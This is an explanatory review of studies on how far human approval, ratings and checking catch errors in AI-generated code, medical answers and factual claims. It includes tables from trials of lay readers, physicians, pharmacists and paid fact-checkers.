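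No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have run hidden tests on the individual programs that users voted for, which a direct update of Kabir's 77% would require. Wen and colleagues tested programs that people had judged, in an experiment with APPS benchmark problems, but they were studying how training on approval affects a model.

### Accepted code in real projects

Developers' acceptance of code suggestions in everyday work is a poor substitute for testing the code. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) analyses 66,329 interactions at a large technology company. Developers and projects with a history of accepting suggestions were more likely to accept the next one. Acceptance was also more common with older versions of the editing software, which is unlikely to reflect better code.

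Since 2023, many coding assistants have become agents that can write code, run tests and repair failures before the user sees the result. Leith (2026), in *Between the Commits*, followed a project in which Anthropic's Claude, working as an agent, wrote an entire 21,000-line tool, including its tests. In 14.3% of the steps where Claude generated code, the tests caught an error before Claude committed the code (saved it to the project's history). A user looking only at the committed code would not see these errors.

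The tests did not check what Claude told the user, and about one in four or five of its replies contained a factual error. Its statements were 94.3% accurate when it reported or verified a fact and 79.4% accurate when it proposed a design fix. This was a single project, and Claude decided what to test, so other errors could have gone undetected. Still, it is a useful contrast with GPT-3.5 because immediate testing can remove many code errors while leaving mistakes in the explanations and advice that users rely on to decide what to do next.

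In the real sessions collected for *SWE-chat* (2026), users of these agents pushed back after roughly 46% of prompts. Some of these objections were probably about taste or a change of plan, so the figure is not an error rate. But a rating of the finished session would miss most of the objections.

In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu (2026) ran static analysis on 302,600 commits by five AI assistants. Depending on the assistant, between 7.5% and 14.8% of commits introduced at least one issue, and 22.7% of the tracked issues were still in the latest version of the project. The issues ranged from untidy code to security flaws, so these percentages don't measure how many programs fail.

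Human programmers leave flaws too. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compares pull requests (proposed changes to a project) from five coding agents and from people. Overall, no class of vulnerability was significantly more common in the agents' code than in the human code. Passwords or keys written directly into the code appeared in 0.9% of the agents' pull requests and 2.2% of the human ones. But the rate for individual agents ranged from 0.5% for Codex and Cursor to 3.3% for Claude Code.

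*Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) cites one study that linked AI adoption to more rework and reviewing, and another that found no significant difference in how well developers could maintain the code afterwards.

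## How lay readers judge and use medical answers

Someone with a medical question cannot test an answer the way a programmer can test code by running it. They can judge the answer by how it reads and by what they already know, or they can act on it. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) asked lay people to rate answers. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) studied what people decided to do after talking with a chatbot.

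### Doctors' answers and GPT-3's

In a 2025 study in NEJM AI, Shekar and colleagues took 150 questions and doctors' answers from HealthTap, a site where physicians reply to patients. They had a version of GPT-3 older than ChatGPT answer the same questions. Four physicians marked each GPT-3 answer as accurate (3 points), maybe accurate (2) or inaccurate (1). The 56% of answers that scored at least 10 of the 12 possible points counted as high accuracy, and the other 44% as low accuracy.

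The researchers then picked 30 answers of each kind, plus 30 by doctors, and ran three experiments with 100 online participants each. In the first, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer, and were right about half the time. In the second, the 96 participants left after exclusions each rated ten answers without knowing who had written them. Scores below are out of 5, except validity, which was a yes-or-no question.

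| Rating | Doctors | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

Doctors' answers came last in every row, probably in part because participants found them harder to understand. They scored 3.97 for clarity, against 4.58 and 4.48 for the two kinds of AI answer. Some of the doctors' answers printed in the paper are terse notes or full of typing errors. When a patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema (air trapped under the skin), the doctor said no and explained that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which needs a drainage tube. GPT-3's answer was easier to read but much less useful. It said the surgery might help but that there was no guarantee.

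The best-known result is that people rated low-accuracy AI answers about as highly as doctors' answers, with no statistically significant difference. They still rated the low-accuracy AI answers below the accurate ones, and the doctors' answers lowest of all. On validity, the low-accuracy AI answers scored 6 points above the doctors' answers and 8 points below the accurate AI answers.

That 8-point gap was not statistically significant either. If readers saw no real difference between accurate and inaccurate AI answers, gaps as large as those in the first three rows would still appear 12% to 18% of the time. But the lack of a significant result doesn't show that readers saw no difference. In the third experiment, 100 new participants rated answers from the same set and again called more of the accurate AI answers valid, by roughly 5 to 10 points depending on the label they saw.

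If "valid" counts as approval and low accuracy counts as wrong, readers approved 87% of the wrong answers (*f* = 0.87) and 95% of the accurate ones (*t* = 0.95). The ratio *f*/*t* is 0.92, slightly worse than in the screenshot experiment by Warren and colleagues. With 44% of answers wrong, 42% of the approved ones would be wrong, so relying on readers' approval was hardly better than accepting every answer. Rejection was more informative, because readers rejected 13% of the wrong answers and only 5% of the accurate ones.

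### What counted as low accuracy

These figures depend on the physicians' marks, and "low accuracy" includes more than wrong answers. The physicians' instructions defined "maybe" as information that was open to debate or depended heavily on the situation. An answer with three maybes and a yes went into the low group, even though no physician had found a false statement in it.

The four physicians also knew they were marking an AI's answers. Shekar and colleagues later asked six other physicians to mark GPT-3's and the doctors' answers without knowing the source, with three physicians marking each answer. GPT-3's answers averaged 8.11 out of 9 and the doctors' averaged 8.24. Three of the original physicians, who knew the source, gave GPT-3's answers 7.00 and the doctors' 8.12.

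With three markers, a score of 6 points or fewer counted as low accuracy. Given the average and spread of the blind marks, at most 17% of GPT-3's answers can have scored that low, compared with 44% in the original marking. The first physicians may have been prejudiced against a machine, or knowing the source may have made them look harder and find real faults. The data fit both explanations. If prejudice was the main cause, lay readers were right to trust some of the answers in the low-accuracy group.

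The study is also weaker evidence about harm than its summary suggests. The project page, MIT Media Lab's *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, describes participants as showing a high tendency to follow "potentially harmful" advice. Participants did say they would probably follow the low-accuracy answers (3.85 out of 5), but that score was not significantly different from those for the other two groups. The physicians marked accuracy, completeness and how firmly each answer made its claims, but not harm.

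Participants were also imagining themselves as the patient. *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025) reports real behavior from a survey of 297 people. Of the 63 who had used chatbots for health information, 30 had followed the advice and 12 had cross-checked it. Both rates were lower than for search engines or health websites.

### Calling it a doctor's answer

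In the third experiment, Shekar and colleagues randomly told participants that all the answers came from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor assisted by AI. The table shows the average trust ratings.

| Actual source | Labeled "doctor" | Labeled "AI" | Labeled "doctor assisted by AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 4.15 | 3.87 | 3.75 |
| High-accuracy AI | 4.55 | 4.10 | 4.10 |
| Low-accuracy AI | 4.09 | 3.93 | 4.01 |

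The doctor label significantly raised trust in accurate AI answers, by 0.45 points, but had no significant effect on trust in low-accuracy ones. This is mildly encouraging, since more trust in the low-accuracy answers would have made them more dangerous. But only about 33 people saw each label, and the doctor label hardly affected any of the other ratings. Saying that a doctor had worked with an AI did not raise ratings compared with saying that the AI had worked alone.

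### From ratings to decisions

Bean and colleagues ran a randomized trial with 1,298 British adults between August and October 2024. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions, from a cold to a pulmonary embolism. For each scenario, they agreed on the best of five courses of action: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, the emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors independently listed the conditions each scenario might indicate.

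Participants completed up to two scenarios as if the symptoms were their own. They chose a course of action and named the conditions behind their choice. Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ (which searches the web before it answers). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and the website of Britain's National Health Service. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

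| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| Average of the models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group did about as well as the people with chatbots at choosing a course of action, and significantly better at naming a relevant condition. Their odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, which implies a success rate of no more than about 48%. The usual summary, that chatbots were "no better" than a web search, is therefore slightly too favorable to the chatbots.

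The 94.9% may somewhat overstate the models' accuracy. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, and wrong guesses were not penalized, so naming more conditions raised the chance of a match. Participants named only 1.33 on average.

### Where the information was lost

In the chats, the models mentioned a relevant condition 66% to 73% of the time, compared with 95% when they had the full scenario. The main problem seems to be that people didn't tell the models enough. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found 16 opened with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned further symptoms later.

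The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, gives the example of a participant whose scenario described gallstones. The participant told the chatbot about severe stomach pains lasting an hour but left out details of their severity, location and frequency, and the chatbot suggested indigestion. The report also attributes about half of the mistakes to users. That seems to be a misreading of the 16-in-30 figure, which counts incomplete first messages, including some from conversations that may have ended well.

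The models made errors of their own. Two participants given the same scenario, a brain hemorrhage, told GPT-4o about a bad headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One added that the headache had come on suddenly and was the worst ever, and GPT-4o told that person to go to the emergency room. It advised the other to rest in a dark room and consider painkillers. A doctor would have asked how the headache began. Another chatbot advised its British user to call a partial American phone number, and then the Australian emergency line.

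A second problem was that participants often left out the right condition after the model had mentioned it. Relevant conditions came up in about two-thirds of chats but in only about a third of final answers, so participants dropped at least half of those correct suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per chat, and 34.0% of the suggestions were correct. Of the conditions participants finally named, 38.7% were correct, so they were choosing from the suggestions only slightly better than chance.

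If every condition that participants named came from the chat, going from 34.0% to 38.7% correct implies an *f*/*t* ratio of about 0.82. That is close to the ratios in the rating experiments, 0.88 for Warren's screenshots and 0.92 for Shekar's medical answers, although here people were making a decision and could ask as many questions as they liked. When the researchers asked participants to justify their choices, one said that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another had held back a symptom to test whether the chatbot's suggestions fitted it, which is a much better method.

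The models alone chose the wrong course of action 44% of the time, so most of the shortfall on this measure existed before any user was involved. Even if their advice had been passed on perfectly, many people would still have chosen wrongly. Participants tended to underestimate how urgent their scenario was, with or without a chatbot.

Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these results. Models sometimes scored over 80% on medical exam questions about conditions on which their users scored under 20%. When GPT-4o played the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and it did poorly on different scenarios than they did. These differences are a reason for caution about any study that uses a language model in place of the user, including the training experiments by Liang and colleagues.

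### Replies and newer trials

An OpenAI spokesperson told the New York Times that the company had retired the model used in the trial, and that its current models were significantly better at health questions and about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. Those figures come from OpenAI's internal data. More follow-up questions should help with incomplete messages, but they would help less when people are given the right suggestion and choose another.

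Ethan Goh, who leads a Stanford network that evaluates medical AI, objected that people may talk differently about their own health than about a made-up scenario. Real patients might do better than people given a scenario, because they know where it hurts and don't have to pick the relevant facts out of a page of text, or worse, because they may be frightened and have no written account of their symptoms.

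In Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself*, a co-author of the trial answers the complaint about old models by arguing that studies of newer systems suggest the same problems remain. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) found that OpenAI's health product underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies. But the researchers used scenarios written by clinicians, so the test cannot show whether ordinary people benefit more from chatbots now than they did in 2024.

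A large Chinese trial should show whether a different model helps. The registry entry for Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* lists 6,360 participants and a completion date of July 2025. The researchers assigned people to DeepSeek or a search engine and planned to compare their decisions with their guesses before getting any help, according to Veeva's *The diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration*. Bean's trial had no such baseline. The Chinese trial's results do not appear to be public yet.

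The best recent evidence from real patients comes from *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, a Google study by Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026). Between November 2025 and May 2026, 802 American adults used Gemini 2.5 Flash to prepare for a doctor's appointment. Some got a plain chatbot, while others got a version instructed to ask about their situation first, then explain what to expect and suggest questions for the doctor.

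Both patients and clinicians rated the structured version higher than the plain chatbot. Among patients who answered the survey, 74% were satisfied with the structured version, compared with 62% for the plain chatbot. Clinicians who didn't know which version they were reading judged 67% of the structured version's completed sessions comprehensive, compared with 51% of the plain chatbot's. But Tan and colleagues found no significant correlation between patients' and clinicians' ratings of the same sessions. Patients' ratings could therefore be used to choose the better version, but there was no sign that they could be used to identify the better conversations.

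The correlation might be low for innocent reasons. Patients rated how prepared they felt, not whether the information was sound. Only one clinician marked each session, and the safety marks were high in every group, so there was little variation to correlate with patients' ratings. The researchers were also looking for at least a moderate correlation, above 0.30, so they could have missed a weaker one. The study also doesn't show whether newer models have fixed the problems seen in Bean's trial, because its patients were preparing for a visit rather than deciding whether to make one.

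### Whether medical training helps

If lay readers miss errors because they lack medical knowledge, doctors should catch more of them. Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025) provide a partial test in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*. They asked ChatGPT 3.5, in German, 70 questions about medicines that health professionals, nearly all physicians, had sent to the drug information centre at Hannover Medical School between June and October 2023. Three doctors then compared ChatGPT's answers with the centre's. One was a "beginner" with one year of experience, one an "advanced" resident with four years, and one an "expert" in clinical pharmacology with 23 years.

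| Evaluator | Preferred the centre's answer | Found errors in ChatGPT's answers | Found errors in the centre's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 98.6% | 45.7% | 5.7% |
| Advanced | 97.1% | 32.9% | 7.1% |
| Expert | 100% | 55.7% | 17.1% |

All three almost always preferred the centre's answer, the opposite of what Shekar's lay readers did. Training alone does not explain the difference. The Hannover questions were more difficult, and the centre's answers were much harder to beat than those of HealthTap's doctors. A senior physician had approved every answer from the centre, and preparing one often took between 30 minutes and two hours.

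The evaluators agreed far less about errors than about which answer was better. Their Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.94 for preference and 0.49 for errors. The beginner found more errors in ChatGPT's answers than the advanced resident did, so the number found did not rise steadily with experience.

The expert found errors in 39 of ChatGPT's answers, the beginner in 32 and the advanced resident in 23. With the expert's verdicts as the reference standard, the beginner missed at least 18% of the faulty answers and the advanced resident at least 41%. These minimums assume that the expert also found errors in every answer the other two flagged. For the centre's answers, 12 of which the expert found faulty, the minimums are 67% and 58%. Some of those errors were omissions, such as failing to mention that a blood-pressure drug could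 be causing a patient's depression.

The study was nominally blind, but the evaluators, who also co-authored the paper, recognized ChatGPT's answers at least 98.6% of the time. Those answers were typically more than twice as long as the others. Physicians in Shekar's study rated AI answers lower when they knew the source, so the Hannover preferences may partly reflect the same attitude.

Comparing lay and expert verdicts on the same answers would be a better test. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes one such comparison, of 94 answers from ChatGPT-4.0. Both experts and non-experts judged 31% of the answers correct, and the two groups agreed on 34%. If the 34% is a simple percentage, the groups gave opposite verdicts on about two-thirds of the answers. The review does not report which group was more lenient.

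Medical training does help readers catch errors like the worst ones in Hannover. ChatGPT described Actrapid, a brand of insulin, as a painkiller, and tazobactam, which doctors give alongside an antibiotic, as a sedative. A doctor who knows these drugs can reject both statements from memory, but most patients would have to look the names up.

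## What changes when readers can check the answer

A patient who looks up Actrapid will quickly find that it is insulin. Search results, evidence and more time do help readers catch wrong answers, but less than we would expect if those answers won approval mainly because readers couldn't check them. Even people paid to check answers make many mistakes, and many readers with a search engine one click away don't use it.

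### Checking as a paid task

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind paid people to judge whether single sentences written by an AI were accurate. The 1,918 sentences came from replies that Gemini, then called Bard, gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. The reference standard was the majority verdict of three trained fact-checkers. The paid raters had no such training, but they could search the web as much as they liked and were told to put quality above speed.

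Working without help, they matched the reference standard 75.1% of the time. People whose only task was to check still got about one verdict in four wrong. They made some of those mistakes by rejecting true sentences, so this overall error rate is not the missed-error rate, *f*.

The researchers also built an AI fact-checker from Gemini 1.5 Pro. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict, using agreement between runs as a measure of confidence. Its verdicts were right 87.7% of the time, well above the human raters' accuracy. But its confidence was 62% or lower on 280 sentences, about 15% of the set. On those sentences, it was right only 60.5% of the time.

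The figures below cover only these 280 sentences, the ones on which people could still add something. Separate groups of about 72 raters saw different parts of the fact-checker's output.

| What raters saw | Accuracy where the AI verdict was right | Accuracy where it was wrong | Accuracy overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
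| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% is an estimate from the other figures in its row and the fact-checker's 60.5% accuracy.)

Showing raters only the evidence, without the AI fact-checker's verdict, raised their accuracy by eight points where that verdict was right. Where it was wrong, the evidence did not measurably lower their accuracy. For example, a quotation giving the vitamin C content of strawberries is useful to a rater even if the AI drew the wrong conclusion from it.

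Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict helped raters more when the verdict was right, but made them much less accurate when it was wrong. Overall, they did not do significantly better than raters with no help. A verdict with only a confidence score also misled people, while a verdict alone did not significantly lower their accuracy. This over-reliance mattered because the verdicts on these sentences were wrong about 40% of the time. On the sentences where the fact-checker's confidence was high, it was more accurate than people, so deferring to it would usually have been sensible.

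### Time, pay and practice

Every form of AI help made raters slower. Those who saw search results without selected quotations took the longest, yet they did no better than raters without help. Extra reading time therefore doesn't explain why the quotations worked, though none of these comparisons varied time alone.

Jain and colleagues also offered some raters double pay for an accuracy of at least 80%. These raters slowed down too, but their overall accuracy hardly changed. Without AI help, their accuracy on the sentences that the fact-checker got wrong rose from 61.4% to 67.1%. But the bonus did not stop raters from following the fact-checker's wrong verdicts when they saw them.

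Practice made more difference. In a later round with the same pool of raters, people without help scored 74.1% on the 280 sentences, up from 67.3%. By then, showing the evidence no longer gave a significant benefit, and showing everything, including the verdict and its confidence score, lowered accuracy to 70.0%. The rise from 71.3% to 79.3% therefore applies to fairly inexperienced checkers. It may be the more relevant result for chatbot users, since few of them have practised on dozens of sentences.

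### Deciding whether to check

Outside such jobs, people have to decide whether an answer is worth checking. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) recorded what 199 people did when they had that choice. In 2025, each participant answered six multiple-choice questions, each shown with an answer from a chatbot running on GPT-4.1. Three of the chatbot's answers were right and three were wrong, in a random arrangement. Participants could message the chatbot, click a button that opened a Google search, or use any other source. A browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

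The researchers also varied the chatbot's manner at random. The warm version began its answers with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to explore the topic further. The neutral version gave the same information plainly.

On any one question, 36% to 38% of participants opened no other page. Most people were consistent, with 82 opening an ordinary website for all six questions and 63 never opening one. People were not detectably more or less likely to look elsewhere when the chatbot's answer was wrong. Checking would catch far more errors if wrong answers prompted it more often than right ones.

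The chatbot's answer also strongly influenced participants, even though they had a search button. Their odds of answering correctly were about eight times as high when the chatbot had given them the right answer.

After the six questions, participants rated how far they trusted chatbots in general. People one standard deviation higher in trust (just over one point on a seven-point scale) had about 1.7 times the odds of answering correctly when the chatbot was right, but only 0.7 times the odds when it was wrong, because they agreed with it more in both cases. They were also less likely to open other sources and more likely to put questions to the chatbot itself.

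In the earlier formula, trust raises both *t* and *f*. The two effects cancelled out here because half the answers were wrong. If the chatbot were usually right, people who trusted it more would get more answers right overall, but they would still accept more of its mistakes. However, people answered the trust questions last, so some may have reported low trust because they had just caught the chatbot in an error.

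People who knew more AI terms, such as "hallucination", did better when the chatbot was wrong and not significantly worse when it was right.

Warmth had no detectable effect on checking, but it roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with a wrong answer. The estimate for right answers was almost as large and only just missed significance, so warmth may make people more likely to agree with whatever the chatbot tells them, although Yazan and colleagues emphasize that the effect was significant only for wrong answers. Warmth didn't significantly reduce the number of correct answers people gave when the chatbot was wrong.

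### When checking finds the same mistake

Participants who opened more ordinary websites were no more accurate than those who opened fewer. That result depends heavily on the questions. The researchers chose questions on which online sources conflict, and made the chatbot's wrong answer the most common misleading answer in the search results. One question was which non-primate animals were the first to show that they could recognize themselves in a mirror. The chatbot's answer was Asian elephants, and several websites give the same answer, but the study of bottlenose dolphins came out in 2001, five years before the one on elephants. A participant who checked could easily have found what looked like confirmation. People may also have opened more pages when they were unsure, which would hide some of the benefit of checking.

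People who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate, and Yazan and colleagues suggest doing so. The evidence is weak, because individuals were no more accurate on the questions where they used these tools more. The kind of person who uses several AI tools may be more accurate anyway.

The participants probably checked more than most users do. The search button was right beside the chatbot, and they knew that the extension was recording them. Most people who started the survey gave up after the introduction, and the researchers attribute this to the need to install the extension.

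### What people say they do

The best large source on everyday use is a May 2025 survey by Warren and colleagues of 1,000 American adults who used an AI chatbot at least once a month. Of the respondents, 94.7% said they checked answers some of the time, 3.9% said they never did, and 1.4% said they always did.

This is self-reported, and "some of the time" could mean checking anywhere from 1% to 99% of answers. Respondents also agreed only weakly with every description of their habits. On a five-point scale, agreement averaged 3.41 for often double-checking answers and 3.12 for not fact-checking unless the information seems obviously false. People who check only what seems obviously false will mostly miss plausible errors.

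The most common ways to check were searching online and reviewing the sources the chatbot supplied. About 39% said an important or high-stakes subject prompted them to check. In separate interviews with eight users, one said they would probably skip the sources if rushed. The same person took a high-confidence label to mean that the AI had already verified its answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that".

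Many people may also feel they don't need to check. In the survey, 79% were at least moderately confident that they could judge an answer's accuracy. Yet 81% said a chatbot had given them false or inaccurate information in the previous 30 days, and that figure can reflect only the errors they noticed.

### Satisfied evaluators, faulty answers

Evaluators can overlook bad sources even when their form asks about them. For *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues at the University of Aveiro in Portugal put 23 prompts to ChatGPT (GPT-4o), Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Le Chat (Mistral Medium 3). Three evaluators from the team rated the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. Two other members, the analysts, assessed the same answers and then looked for problems that the evaluators had missed.

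In the second of three rounds, the form included a question on whether the references were real and came from credible sites. DeepSeek's answer about the power cut that hit Spain and Portugal in April 2025 averaged close to 5 out of 5, although 48 of its sources were missing. All three evaluators gave a good score to a ChatGPT answer about rising crime in Portugal that relied on data up to 2023. When the team asked about refunds for a delayed bus, Le Chat cited rules for flights and gave the wrong phone number for the bus company. The evaluators would have liked Le Chat to consult the company's website, but none reported the wrong number.

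Evaluators tended to like long answers with many references, whether or not the references supported the answer. The references gave people a reason to trust an answer before anyone had opened them.

In the third round, the form asked whether the answer contained anything incorrect, flawed or missing, and evaluators reported a problem in more than 55% of cases. The more direct question may have helped them find errors, but the team had also switched to prompts designed to mislead, several of them about things that don't exist, so there may have been more errors to find. Evaluators still missed some. For example, not all of them noticed when Gemini described the outcomes of an "AI & Democracy Summit" that never took place, citing credible pages on related topics.

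These examples come from a very small study, so they can't be used to estimate how often people miss errors. The evaluators and analysts all belonged to the research team, and nobody outside it checked the analysts' verdicts. Both groups also found the workload overwhelming, which may have made them less careful than a user with a single question.

### What an unchecked approval means

If a reader could have checked an answer but didn't, their approval means that it read well and that they trusted it enough not to check it. Their approval is no better evidence that the answer is correct than approval from a reader who had no way to check.

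The formula from the first section also applies to a mixture of checked and unchecked approvals. Suppose that 20% of answers are wrong. Readers who don't check approve 60% of the wrong answers and 80% of the right ones, while readers who check approve 20% of the wrong answers and 90% of the right ones. These invented rates assume that checking usually works.

| Readers who check | Approval rate for all answers | Well-rated error share |
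|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 15.8% |
| 10% | 76% | 14.7% |
| 50% | 76% | 10.5% |
| All | 76% | 5.3% |

If only one reader in ten checks, the share of well-rated answers that are wrong barely falls. The approval rate is the same in every row because, at these rates, the additional wrong answers that checkers reject are offset by the additional right answers they accept. A developer who saw only the ratings could not tell how many readers had checked.

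Recording whether people opened a source before clicking thumbs-up would help separate the two kinds of approval. It would be a rough measure, since someone can open a page without reading it, or read it and find the same mistake about elephants.

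## Expert audits of medical and drug answers

Few readers check an answer thoroughly, so medical researchers often have experts do it. Most of these audits collect no ratings from ordinary readers, so they give only the error rate *e*.

### How an audit works

Most medical audits follow the same steps:

1. The researchers choose questions, either from patients' searches and doctors' queries or by writing their own.
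2. They put each question to one or more assistants, usually in a fresh conversation, and save the reply.
3. They fix a reference standard, such as a guideline, a fact sheet or an answer that experts prepared beforehand. In some audits, the standard is simply the marker's professional judgment.
4. Experts mark each reply, ideally without knowing which assistant wrote it.
5. In some audits, the experts also grade how much harm could follow if a patient acted on the reply.

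The harm is always potential harm, because nobody in an audit takes the medicine.

### Pharmacists marking drug answers

In 2023, pharmacists at Long Island University tested the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, on real questions that their college's drug information service had received over 16 months. The American Society of Health-System Pharmacists' *Failing to check AI-generated advice could endanger patients* (2023) describes how the pharmacists first researched and answered 45 questions themselves, with a second investigator reviewing each answer. They dropped six questions because too little published evidence existed to settle them. ChatGPT answered the other 39, and the pharmacists judged 10 of its answers satisfactory.

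The failure rate was 74%, but only 10 of the 29 unsatisfactory answers were inaccurate. Twelve were incomplete, 11 did not directly address the question, and some failed in more than one way. Counting only inaccurate answers would have given an error rate of 26%.

In one of the failures, ChatGPT answered that nobody had reported an interaction between Paxlovid, an antiviral for COVID-19, and verapamil, a drug for high blood pressure. In fact, taking them together can lower blood pressure too far. A patient would have had no reason to doubt the answer, and asking for sources would not have helped much, because ChatGPT supplied references in only eight answers, and all eight included some that do not exist.

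Much of the research on drug answers is about one outdated model, GPT-3.5. Al-Arkee, Falade and Paudyal (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Medicines Information*, reviewed studies published up to January 2025 and found 14 that qualified. Ten tested what an AI system had written, and eight of those used GPT-3.5, sometimes alongside other models.

A more recent audit, *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information* (Sametinger, Maas and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes false statements from missing information. In June 2024, the researchers tested Microsoft's Copilot, which ran on GPT-4, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They asked four questions about each of 20 oral cancer drugs: what precautions to take, how to store the drug, what side effects to expect and when to see a doctor, and what interacts with it. They asked each question three times because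 a chatbot can give different answers to the same question.

The reference standard was a set of fact sheets that a German hospital centre uses with its patients. The researchers divided each fact sheet and each chatbot answer into separate statements and matched them up. Completeness is the share of the fact sheet's statements that the chatbot covered, rightly or wrongly. Accuracy is the average score of the matched statements, with 100% for a true statement, 50% for a partly true one and 0% for a false one. For example, if a fact sheet contains five statements and the chatbot covers three, two correctly and one partly correctly, the answer's completeness is 60% and its accuracy is 83%.

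| Average score, June 2024 | Copilot | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 60.2% | 69.3% |
| Accuracy | 92.7% | 97.6% |

Both chatbots gave their most accurate but least complete answers to the question about precautions. A patient who checked every statement in such an answer would have found almost no errors, but would not have learned about the missing precautions.

The accuracy scores are also incomplete because nobody graded the many statements that had no counterpart in the fact sheets. A Gemini feature highlighted passages in green when Google Search found similar content, and only 53.5% of these passages matched anything in the fact sheets.

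The same feature highlighted passages in orange when the search found conflicting content or nothing relevant. The researchers could compare 185 orange passages with the fact sheets, and every one was true. The only false highlighted passages they found were four in green, so treating orange as a warning would have led a patient to doubt true statements without catching the false ones.

### Physicians marking answers to patients

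People's own health questions are usually shorter and vaguer than those a pharmacist receives. For *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) collected 222 questions like those people type into a search engine, such as "How do I get rid of my headache?" Between September and December 2024, they asked four chatbots each question through their public websites, with no further instructions.

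Fifteen physicians then graded the 888 answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. An acceptable answer had to be as good as one a board-certified physician in the relevant specialty would write. The physicians labeled anything worse "problematic" and recorded why. They also labeled an answer "unsafe" if any part of it could harm a patient who acted on it.

The share of problematic answers was 21.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 27.5% for Gemini 1.5 Flash, 31.5% for GPT-4o and 43.2% for Llama (nearly always version 3.1). The share of unsafe answers ranged from 5.0% for Claude to 13.5% for GPT-4o, and was 13.1% for Llama.

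Some unsafe answers contained advice that is correct for most people. GPT-4o suggested water or diluted fruit juice for a constipated baby, but babies under six months should not have water, which can kill them. In other answers, the chatbot accepted the user's account too readily. When a parent asked what to do about a swallowed penny, GPT-4o advised watching the child and calling a pediatrician. It did not check that the object was a penny and not a button battery, which needs emergency removal.

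The most common fault was failing to ask the questions a doctor would ask first. All four chatbots gave problematic answers about bleeding in pregnancy, where the right advice depends on how far along the pregnancy is. Each chatbot left out important information in 18% to 22% of its answers, but Llama included false or outdated content more than three times as often as Claude. Switching to a better chatbot in 2024 would therefore have reduced false statements much more than omissions.

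All four chatbots gave acceptable answers to 80 questions and problematic answers to nine. If they had failed independently, the expected numbers would have been about 49 and two, so some questions were probably harder for all of them. But the same physician marked all four answers to a given question, and differences in how strictly physicians marked would have produced the same pattern.

Draelos and colleagues did not ask patients to rate the answers, but we can make a rough estimate of what patients would have approved using the *f*/*t* ratio of 0.92 from the lay readers in the experiment by Shekar and colleagues. With that ratio, about 20% of the Claude answers and about 41% of the Llama answers that patients approved would have been problematic, which is almost the same as the models' error rates.

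The paper also estimates that chatbots give over two million unsafe answers a month, by applying the 5% rate to 43 million questions. This estimate is much less well supported than the 5% rate because it assumes that people's real questions are as hard to answer safely as these 222.

### Questions that members of the public wrote

For a competition at Penn State, 34 students and staff wrote 212 prompts about real or imagined health problems and put them to their choice of ChatGPT (on GPT-4o or GPT-3.5), Gemini 1.5 Pro or Llama 3 8B. Nine board-certified physicians marked the answers for accuracy and possible harm, according to *Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?* (2025). They judged 76.2% of the answers accurate, according to Penn State's *Calling Doctor GPT*. Answers did well in obstetrics and gynecology and worst in internal medicine, neurology and dermatology.

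The prompts are more varied than a researcher's list would be, but they came from a competition, which differs somewhat from ordinary use. The organizers gave prizes for the most accurate answers and a prize for the answer most likely to cause harm, so some participants may have been trying to produce a bad answer. The 76.2% figure also combines results from four models of very different ability, and participants decided how often to use each one.

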